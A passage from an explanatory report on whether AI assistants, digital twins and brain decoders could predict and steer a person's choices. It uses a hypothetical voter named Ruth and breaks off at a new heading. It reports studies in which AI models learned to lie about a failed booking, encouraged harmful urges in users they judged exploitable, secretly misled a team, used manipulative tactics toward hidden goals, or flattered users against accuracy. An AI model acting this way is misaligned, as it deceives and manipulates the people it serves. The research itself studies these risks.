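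Free thought was much harder to decode. When the researchers asked participants to think of something like a favorite film quote, the decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish the output because they could not tell whether it represented what participants had been thinking.

The researchers also built two safeguards. One trains a decoder of attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence, and it worked well on recorded data. The other keeps the decoder locked until the user silently says a password. In tests with one participant, the system correctly identified whether she had said it 98.75 percent of the time. Both safeguards protect users from accidental decoding of inner speech, but a company that wanted to listen in could leave them out. Refusing to supply examples of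 inner speech would not be enough to protect a user either, since decoders trained only on attempted speech still picked up inner speech above chance.

How well these methods work also depends on the person. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* reports an implant study in which two participants silently spoke eight words. The decoder identified the word correctly 79 percent of the time for one participant and 23 percent for the other, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

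### Decoding without surgery

Nobody will implant electrodes in Ruth's brain to win a vote about a street. Recording from outside the skull is safer than using implants and could be used on many more people, but the skull and the distance from the brain weaken and blur the signal.

The strongest recent result comes from Meta. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each in an MEG scanner while they typed 22,000 sentences. Their system, Brain2Qwerty v2, reconstructed the sentences with an average word error rate of 39 percent. The best participant's rate was 22 percent, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. Accuracy kept rising as the researchers added data, so 39 percent is unlikely to be the limit.

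These people were moving their fingers, though. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) calls this the catch, because the patients who need such a system cannot type. The need to type also limits the threat to privacy, since people can keep a sentence private by not typing it.

Accuracy depends heavily on the type of scanner. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), on the first version of Brain2Qwerty, reports that the system got 32 percent of characters wrong with MEG and 67 percent with EEG. Ruth's headband uses EEG, with far fewer electrodes than a laboratory cap. For speech, *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes it as an open question whether EEG can be improved enough to be useful.

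Some of the apparent progress in decoding words without surgery came mostly from the timing of words rather than from brain activity. The decoder in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* took a three-second stretch of recording from the start of each word a person heard, and processed all the stretches in a sentence together. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, noticed that neighboring stretches overlap. From the overlap, a decoder can work out when the next word began and roughly how long each word lasted, which helps to distinguish "the" from "government". They replaced the brain recordings with artificial signals that had the same overlap. On a test with 50 common words, the decoder was right 22.0 percent of the time with the artificial signals and 22.3 percent with the real ones. When it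 had to identify each word separately from real recordings, accuracy fell to 9.5 percent.

Removing the shortcut helped with whole sentences, because the program had to learn from the brain signal. With help from a language model, the new decoder had a word error rate of 65.6 percent using one recording of each word, and 36.6 percent using five. Those figures come from one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech in the scanner. The vocabulary was 92 words, and the program was given the number of words in each sentence and the time each word began.

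A person speaking silently does nothing visible to mark where a word starts, which *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech*, a short review, identifies as a basic obstacle. Researchers get around this by telling people what to imagine and when. In *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues, 2026), one man imagined saying a digit from zero to nine 12,000 times. After training on about four hours of these trials, a simple program identified the digit 22.6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. This result may overstate how well the program decoded inner speech, because the digit was on the screen while the man imagined saying it and the program could have picked up what he saw.

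Training on the individual may become less necessary here too. *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) reports decoding imagined words above chance in people left out of the training data, though this is still far from decoding whole sentences.

### Predicting the brain's response

An encoding model does the reverse of a decoder, predicting how the brain will respond to a picture, sound or text. Tang and colleagues needed a separate one for each volunteer, but d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues at Meta built one for people in general, which they describe in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026). Their model, TRIBE v2, predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text.

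TRIBE v2 uses existing AI models to convert a film's images, soundtrack and dialogue into numbers, from which it predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain and at others deeper inside. The researchers trained it on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people who had watched videos or listened to stories. They tested it on scans from another 695 people, which brought the total to 1,118 hours.

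TRIBE v2 predicts an average response for people who were not in its training data. On the dataset with the clearest scans, its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's actual average, about twice the correlation for a typical participant's own scan. A single scan contains a lot of noise that averaging removes, so the model's prediction can be closer to the group average than most participants' scans are.

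To better predict one person's brain responses, the researchers trained the model further on up to an hour of that person's scans. This improved the predictions on every test dataset, and they were two to four times as good as those of a simpler model trained on that person alone. TRIBE v2 can learn something about an individual brain, but without scans of Ruth it could only predict an average person's responses, like a digital twin based only on the town's typical answers.

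It also leaves out what she would do next. D'Ascoli and colleagues say their model is fundamentally limited because it treats the brain as a "passive observer". The model can predict the brain's response to a film about traffic, but it cannot predict how someone would vote.

### Searching for a stimulus

If a model can predict how a brain will respond to a sentence, someone could try thousands of sentences on the model and keep the one predicted to produce the response they want. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did something similar in monkeys, using a model of the visual system to design images that activated chosen groups of neurons.

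Bracher, Intes and Radev (2026), in *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference*, took a first step toward this with TRIBE v2. They had language models write sets of news headlines, varying six qualities that included how positive, certain and formal the headlines sounded. A speech program read the headlines aloud, and TRIBE v2 simulated an average brain's response. The researchers then trained another program on 10,000 or 20,000 of these examples to infer the six qualities from the simulated response alone. It did this reasonably well, though less well on headlines from a language model that was not used in its training.

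The experiment used simulated brain responses and, as Bracher and colleagues acknowledge, did not measure brain activity. TRIBE v2 uses a language model to process text, so information about a headline's tone could pass from that model into the simulated response and be recovered from it, regardless of how real brains respond. Bracher and colleagues still suggest using the approach in neuromarketing to refine material against predicted responses before paying for studies with people.

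Even a sentence that reliably evoked the chosen response in Ruth's brain might not change her mind. If the campaign found a line about the clinic that produced strong activity in regions associated with emotional pain, she might vote yes for her mother's sake, or she might resent a campaign that uses sick people to sell a street plan and vote no. TRIBE v2 cannot predict which, because its training data do not include what people believed before and after each film.

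The campaign could fill that gap by scanning people and asking their opinions before and after they read each line. But it could then pick the line that changes the most minds from the opinions alone, without the scanner. A brain model would be worth using only if it predicted those changes better or more cheaply than a survey or an ordinary language model.

### What the body adds to the log

Many of the most impressive brain decoders recover information that the company behind Ruth's assistant already has. Decoders of heard or read language reveal which words reached her, but the assistant supplied those words. Brain2Qwerty reconstructs what people type but gets four words in ten wrong, and the chat log already contains every word Ruth typed. Her inner speech would be new information, but decoding even part of it currently takes an implant or a scanner, and usually the person's help.

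Her watch is a more realistic source of new information. It can show that her heart was racing at three in the morning, even if she never mentioned it. The watch cannot show what she was thinking about, but the log often can. Together they give the company a rough and often mistaken record of which subjects affect her, collected without asking her. The company could also use her pulse as feedback while the assistant talks to her. Researchers have already tried giving a persuading chatbot live heart-rate and pupil data. Legal definitions of neural data differ on whether they include signals from the rest of the body.

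## From predicting choices to steering them

If a company's model predicts how Ruth's choice depends on what the assistant shows her, the company can try out many messages on the model and show her only the one that works best for its client. Being able to predict her choices does not by itself give the company control over them.

### Running the model in reverse

Write the model as

*P(choice | history, input)*

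This is the probability that someone with a given history will make a given choice after seeing a given input, such as a headline, a price or a reply. To predict, the company enters Ruth's history and the input and reads off the probability. To steer, it enters her history and a target choice, and a second program searches through the inputs:

*best input = the input with the highest P(target choice | history, input)*

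Suppose the assistant offers Ruth two articles about the street plan, one for and one against, and the campaign pays whenever someone opens the one in favor. The company can give that article any of three headlines. These are invented probabilities that a reader will choose it over the other article:

| Headline | Ruth | Average user |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air on the main street | 30% | 40% |
| Shops expect more customers | 35% | 50% |
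| Drop-off bays planned at the clinic | 55% | 35% |

With the headline about air, Ruth will probably read the article against the plan, but the headline about the clinic will probably lead her to read the one in favor, a gain of 25 percentage points. A company that knew only the average user would pick the headline about shops and gain 5 points with Ruth. Her data are valuable here only because the two columns differ so much.

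Choices often come in a series, and each input then becomes part of the history for the next choice. A program may do better by accepting a poor result now to get good ones later. Engineers train programs to plan this way with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favors the actions that lead to high total scores. This may take hundreds of thousands of attempts, more than any volunteer would sit through, but the program can train on a model of a person instead.

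### An adversary in three games

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a small neural network to predict people's next move in a game from their earlier moves and the results. They then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to push the network's choices toward a target. Finally, they had the adversary play against new people recruited online.

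In the first game, players repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would pay. It tried to get players to choose one particular square as often as possible, but it had to put exactly 25 rewards on each, so neither square was better overall.

The order of rewards can still influence a player. A player might start out equally likely to choose either square, become 30 percentage points more likely to choose a square after winning there, and ignore losses. The adversary has to place one reward on each square within two rounds. If it rewards left first and right second, the player's chance of choosing left is 65 percent in round two and 54.5 percent in round three. In the opposite order, it is 35 and 45.5 percent. Rewarding left first works because a player who wins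 there will probably miss the later reward on the right. With 25 rewards per square and 100 rounds, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules, far too many to test on people.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on data from 484 earlier players. The 157 new players chose the target square 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected with no preference. In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding the target often, then assigned rewards to the other square on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it. With players who tended to switch back and forth, it placed a reward on the other square just after they had tried it and switched back to the target.

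The second game tested self-control. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could only decide when the rare shapes appeared. The 139 people who played against it made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had no information about the person playing and mainly moved rare shapes toward the end, where the 770 people in the training data had made more mistakes.

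The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, the player received 20 units of money and could invest some with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One version of the adversary, which aimed to earn as much as possible, played against 209 people. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round, and it earned more than a partner that repaid at random. Another version, which played against 155 people, aimed to make both sides' earnings equal. It left a smaller gap in earnings than either the first version or the random partner.

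In a press release from his employer, CSIRO (2021), Dezfouli called the work theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering." The games, however, lack most of what would protect Ruth. Players had no prior opinion about the squares and nobody else to ask, and the adversary controlled every reward. The networks had only three to ten units each and used the same settings for everyone. In the first and third games they also tracked the current player's moves, but the adversary mostly exploited how people in general respond to rewards. The researchers also did not measure beliefs. Someone who keeps clicking on the left square for pennies may have come to believe that it pays better, but that is a much smaller change than changing their mind about a street.

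*Learning to Lie* comes a little closer to persuasion. In the study, teams of three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant that was secretly working against them. The assistant used a model of how the players' trust in it changed to influence each team's decisions. It harmed the teams both when the model was based on earlier research and when it was learned from data.

### Does a better model steer better?

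Dezfouli and colleagues' simulations suggest that training an adversary on a model of human players can make it better at steering their choices. They trained one adversary on Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards, and another on a network that imitated human players. Against that network, the first adversary got the target choice 58 percent of the time and the second got it 76 percent of the time.

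But a good rule of thumb can do about as well as a trained model. The first game came from a competition, announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), to test whether mathematical models or psychological principles are better at influencing choices. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem entered a hand-written rule based on the idea that people like regularity, which they describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). The rule placed rewards on the target square at regular, slowly lengthening intervals, and broke off the pattern whenever the player tried the other square.

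The 262 people who played against this rule chose the target 69.8 percent of the time. This was the best result in the competition and almost exactly what the neural network's adversary had achieved with other players. The rule reacted to each player's moves but used no model fitted to anyone's data. The people who played against it earned no more than they would have by choosing at random.

The organizers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), nevertheless concludes that mathematical models were the most successful. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule was based on CATIE, a model that combines several known tendencies, such as sticking with one's last choice. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the competition had two tracks, one for schedules fixed in advance and one for programs that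 reacted to the player. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' rule was in the reactive track and beat the best fixed schedule by about five points. If the organizers compared only fixed schedules, both conclusions can be right. A good model helps when the schedule must be set in advance, but a simple rule may be enough for a program that can react to the player's choices. Daily contact with Ruth might therefore be more useful to the company behind her assistant than an elaborate digital twin.

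### Finding traces of an adversary

A player who has met such an adversary may show signs of it. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) modeled players in two of these games with a network that has only four internal numbers, few enough to inspect. When the same event repeats, such as choosing a square and winning nothing, the network settles into a stable tendency, called a fixed point. In the two-square game, the adversary moved a fixed point for unrewarded choices from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds, or from about 44 to 75 percent in probability. The fixed points for rewarded choices did not change detectably.

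These numbers support the claim that the adversary changed how people responded to receiving no reward. That is narrower than the claim in one abstract of the study, which describes the adversary as reshaping the "entire attractor landscape" of decisions. The narrower claim fits the tactics in Dezfouli and colleagues' simulations, where the adversary saved rewards by withholding them for a while from players who already favored the target.

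George and colleagues propose fitting such a network to each user's behavior log and flagging anyone whose fixed point lies outside the normal range. An auditor would need to know both what users chose and what they got for it, which usually only the company knows. In the study, players' behavior before meeting the adversary also predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The players who resisted, about 36 percent, had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. George and colleagues see this as a way to identify people at risk, but an adversary could use it to choose targets.

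### Steering that nobody planned

Ruth's assistant could also change her without any campaign paying for it. Suppose it shows her one article a day about the street plan, and its developers train it to get as many clicks as possible. She opens calm articles 30 percent of the time. She opens angry ones 20 percent of the time for the first three days and 50 percent after that, because by then she is angry too. Over ten days, calm articles would get an average of 3 clicks and angry ones 4.1. A program that maximized today's clicks would choose calm articles, but one that maximized clicks over ten days would choose angry ones, even though nobody at the company had set out to make her angry.

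*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll and others, proposed a way to catch unwanted shifts in users' preferences before a system's release. Developers would estimate how the system would change users' preferences, decide which changes count as safe, and penalize the system in training for any others. In simulations, systems trained with the penalty changed preferences in ways closer to those considered safe. The estimates are harder to check with real users, because nobody can observe their preferences directly.

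Carroll later studied the same problem in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models to get approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users described harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded this, the model learned to recognize those users from what they revealed about themselves and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

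Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed these changes. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to talking users out of their trip. All of the users were themselves language models, and the researchers had deliberately made some of them easy to exploit. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens in commercial assistants. (Developers can also do it on purpose, by training reward models that select persuasive replies.)

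### Memory and flattery

A milder form of the problem, common in real assistants, is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Stored information about the user often makes it worse.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked several models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted how often the advice did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Without any information about a user, this happened 30 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a memory profile, a summary of one student's chats, raised these figures by 45 and 33 percentage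 points. Adding the chats themselves raised them by only 12 and 2 points. This suggests that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, mattered more than what the model knew about the student. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

The students also rated short explanations of political issues, and here better prediction did lead to more tailoring. Giving the model access to their chats made the explanations reflect their views more closely, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views correctly.

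Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, traced part of the problem to how memory systems summarize conversations. They wrote artificial chats in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then had models answer a related question. On moral questions it had originally answered correctly, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken view 5.7 percent of the time when it had the full chat. It switched 41.2 percent of the time when it instead had short extracts stored by a memory system called Mem0. The extracts often kept the user's opinion and left out the assistant's objections. If the user had accepted a correction during the chat, the rate with Mem0 was 6.9 percent. Memory could also improve answers when the stored belief was right.

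*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary sycophancy because the user doesn't have to mention the opinion again. Ruth might ask a neutral question about traffic and get an answer slanted by something she wrote in March. How often this happens in everyday use is unclear. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a median failure rate of 97 percent across 18 models, but they searched for test cases that triggered the failure. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested in these studies.

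Flattery of this kind counts as steering only if someone has chosen what the user should come to believe. It could entrench Ruth's opposition to the street plan, which is the opposite of what the campaign wants. These studies also measured what the models wrote, not whether it changed anyone's opinion.

### What prediction needs to become control

A more accurate model of a person gives its owner more power to steer that person's choices only if it is better at predicting how an input will change them, but the tests of digital twins mostly measured how well the twins predicted answers.

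Steering choices requires a causal model, one that predicts what will happen if the company itself chooses the input. Suppose 80 percent of townspeople who look up bicycle routes support closing the street. Showing Ruth a bicycle route may not change her view, because the people who looked one up were already cyclists. Behavior logs contain many such correlations. Dezfouli and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training their networks on games in which the players did not choose the rewards, shapes or repayments, but they warn that predictions may fail when an adversary creates situations missing from the training data.

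The company also needs inputs that can affect the choice. In the games, the adversary controlled everything that mattered to the player's earnings. Ruth's assistant is only one influence on her, alongside her sister, the local paper and her own experience of parking near the clinic. A truthful assistant can mention drop-off bays only if the plan includes them.

Repeated contact also makes steering easier, because the program can adjust based on what worked. In the two-square and trust games, the adversary received each of the player's choices within moments. Ruth votes once, by secret ballot, so the company would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what she writes about the plan. Clicks and purchases provide much faster feedback, which should make them easier to steer than votes.

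Finally, the person has to be open to influence. Suppose Ruth's neighbor owns a parking garage on the main street and will vote no whatever anyone tells him. For him, *P(no | history, input)* is 1 for every input, so the company can predict his vote perfectly but cannot change it. The company may predict an undecided voter's choice no better than a coin toss, yet know that one sentence about the clinic would raise her chance of voting yes from 50 to 58 percent.

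## How far AI conversation changes minds and behavior

A model of Ruth can only add to whatever persuasive power an AI has without one. Researchers have measured that power in experiments where the AI usually had no prior information about the other person.

### Against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political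 topic.

The human experts had good reason to try hard, because the best could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the ten positions themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
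| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters read the AI's instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have said at any point. Afterward, they made about 50% more factual claims, but their gain of 1.0 point could have been due to chance.

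The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The claims did not have to be true to persuade, and participants who heard a larger share of false ones were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

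If this is right, the AI beat the debaters by saying more and didn't need special insight into the person it was talking to.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

Opinions about candidates can be harder to move than opinions about policies. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments published in *Nature* in 2025. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him. Similar chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points. The effect may have been smaller in the US partly because many Americans had held firm views of Trump for years.

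*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total, the first of which compared AI conversations with campaign advertising. A real campaign video raised the share who supported letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with four AI models raised it by 20.3 points on average. This comparison rests on one video, because a technical fault made a second, about the minimum wage, appear as a blank page. The researchers used a figure from earlier work in its place. The second experiment tested newer models but included no advertisement.

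Their results also cast some doubt on the idea that AI persuades people through facts. Telling GPT-5 to argue using information cut its effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points, although the same instruction seemed to make the Claude and Grok models slightly more persuasive. Conversations full of sources and figures changed opinions no more than others did. The results with the slowed-down AI show that length and speed matter, but the reason may differ between models.

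### From opinions to actions

People can agree with a chatbot without acting on it, so an overlapping team measured what people did afterwards. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the persuasive chats raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

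The AI versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from zero, so a moderate link may have gone unnoticed.

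The researchers also found that opinions moved mainly among participants who did not yet support the petition, while signatures rose mainly among those who already did. The campaign in Ruth's town might therefore gain more by getting lukewarm supporters to vote than by arguing with Ruth.

The contest with human experts also measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to the charity. Talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but it is easy to persuade someone to give away part of a small windfall, just as it is easy to persuade them to sign a petition.

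### Choosing a sponsored book

A shopping experiment most resembles Ruth's situation, because the participants came to the chatbot for help and the sales pitch was part of that help. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. A computer randomly marked one in five of the books they saw as sponsored, so someone choosing without help would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

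| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Replacing a search engine with a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books. It then worked partly by underselling the other books, which it tended to describe flatly or with caveats in the conversations that ended in a sponsored choice. Ruth's assistant could do the same by describing the drop-off bays at length and giving the shopkeepers' objections half a sentence.

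The warning and label had little effect. The 5.7-point drop could be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a drop of about 12 points. The comparison is also imperfect because Salvi and colleagues recruited the people who saw labels a few weeks after those who did not. Without a label, few participants noticed the steering. Only 22 percent reported any bias in the chatbot that promoted books openly, and 15 percent in the one that hid its aim.

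Participants could also trade their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book however they had found it. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, so most of those who had wanted the book still did. But the 39-point jump is a poor guide to how much an assistant could change Ruth's vote, because few people care much which of several unfamiliar novels they get, and she already leans against the street plan.

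### Manipulative tactics

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, but most lists of manipulative tactics include playing on guilt and inventing deadlines. Google DeepMind ran nine experiments to test whether such tactics work, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The experiments, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

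All participants got one-sided information. Some talked with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that was told to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative tactics. Others talked with a version that had the same goal but was not told to manipulate and was told not to deceive. A control group read cards arguing for the same side. The experiments therefore measured how much more effect the AI had than the one-sided cards.

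In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 percent of the second's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views, and both did so more often than the cards. On investments, the first version was better at strengthening views people already leaned toward, but no better at reversing them. On health supplements, the first version reversed more preferences than the second, and the second strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did.

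Individual tactics had no clear pattern of effects either. People changed their beliefs less when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned another group. But the AI chose when to use each tactic, and it may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that testers need to measure tactics and their effects separately.

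### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in their contest between AI and human experts. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months for either the AI or the canvassers.

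The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up. The small effect that remained is still useful evidence, because participants who had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep doing so months later.

More of the effect remains in studies with shorter follow-ups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of it remained after one month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot raised support for in-state tuition by about 13 percentage points at first and by about 5 points five weeks later. The effect of a video of a teacher making the same case faded at about the same rate.

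The effects of AI conversation faded less in two experiments outside politics. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects on moral judgments that persisted for at least two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found that the gain in humility was as large after 14 days as on the first day. Two weeks is a short time, however, and people are less likely to encounter messages opposing humility than messages opposing a political view.

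These studies used different models and topics, so their figures don't form a single curve. For political opinions, they suggest that more than half of the effect disappears within about a month and most of it within a year. If the assistant argued with Ruth today, much of the effect would be gone when she votes in six weeks. A company whose product she uses every day can avoid almost all of that loss by having the assistant wait until the evening before she votes.

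### Repeated contact

The company could also keep talking to her. Suppose each monthly conversation moves opinions by 10 points and 40 percent of any effect survives a month. The effect would be 14 points after the second conversation and 15.6 after the third, and it would eventually level off at about 17 just after each conversation and 7 just before the next. Repetition could sustain an effect that would otherwise vanish, but on these assumptions the effect would not keep growing.

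The calculation assumes that every conversation is as effective as the first. Later ones might be less effective, because the assistant has already used its best arguments. They might also be more effective, and Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust and feel attached to them.

People can also tire of a repeated message. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment, without AI, in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Repetition increased support for climate measures among people well disposed toward scientific authority, but it made the messages more exhausting to read for the others and reduced their support.

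There is little direct evidence on repeated conversations with AI. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults, who discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with the same model each time. After each session, participants reported how much their opinion had changed. The study had no control group, and only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions. Those who stayed may have been unusually fond of talking with AI.

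### Getting people to listen

Skeptics mainly object that nearly all of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid for their attention. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when people are free to ignore the chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the offer, 73 typed at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to 10,000 voters would produce about 88 conversations. If each had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the campaign would gain about four votes.

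Chen and colleagues nevertheless estimated that chatbots cost less than video advertisements, at $48 to $74 per additional vote compared with $100. This estimate depends on the lopsided assumption that chatbots would work as well on the public as on survey participants, but that advertisements would keep only 1 percent of their effect. That was the lowest guess from 12 experts they consulted. The median guess was 14 percent, which would reduce the cost of advertisements to about $7 per vote, well below the estimate for chatbots.

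Ben Tappin, who co-authored both the contest with experts and the petition experiments, argues more generally in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that how many people see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is. Some content reaches hundreds of times more people than the average, but hardly any is hundreds of times more persuasive. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez expect that most people will still consume little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce.

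These are strong arguments that a campaign could not sway a country by building a chatbot. They apply less well to Ruth's assistant, which already has her attention. By Tappin's own reasoning, attention is the scarcer resource, and a company whose assistant talks to millions of people every day already has it. The company would still need an occasion to persuade them, and Zaman and Garimella found that people seldom express political views in their chats. One line about drop-off bays is also much shorter than a 14-minute argument and would presumably have a much smaller effect.

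Skeptics can also point out that real campaigns have opponents. Only one side argued in these experiments, but in Ruth's town the shopkeepers could use a chatbot too, and the two chatbots' effects might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that equal access would still leave a great deal of power with the companies that build the models, which could decide what positions their models argue for. Ruth's case is even more lopsided, because the shopkeepers would not know what the assistant had told her and so could not answer it as they could a leaflet.

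## What knowledge of the individual adds to persuasion

Few studies have compared how persuasive the same AI is with and without information about a person. That comparison would show how much Ruth's data help the campaign. The largest such study found a very small difference.

### The largest test

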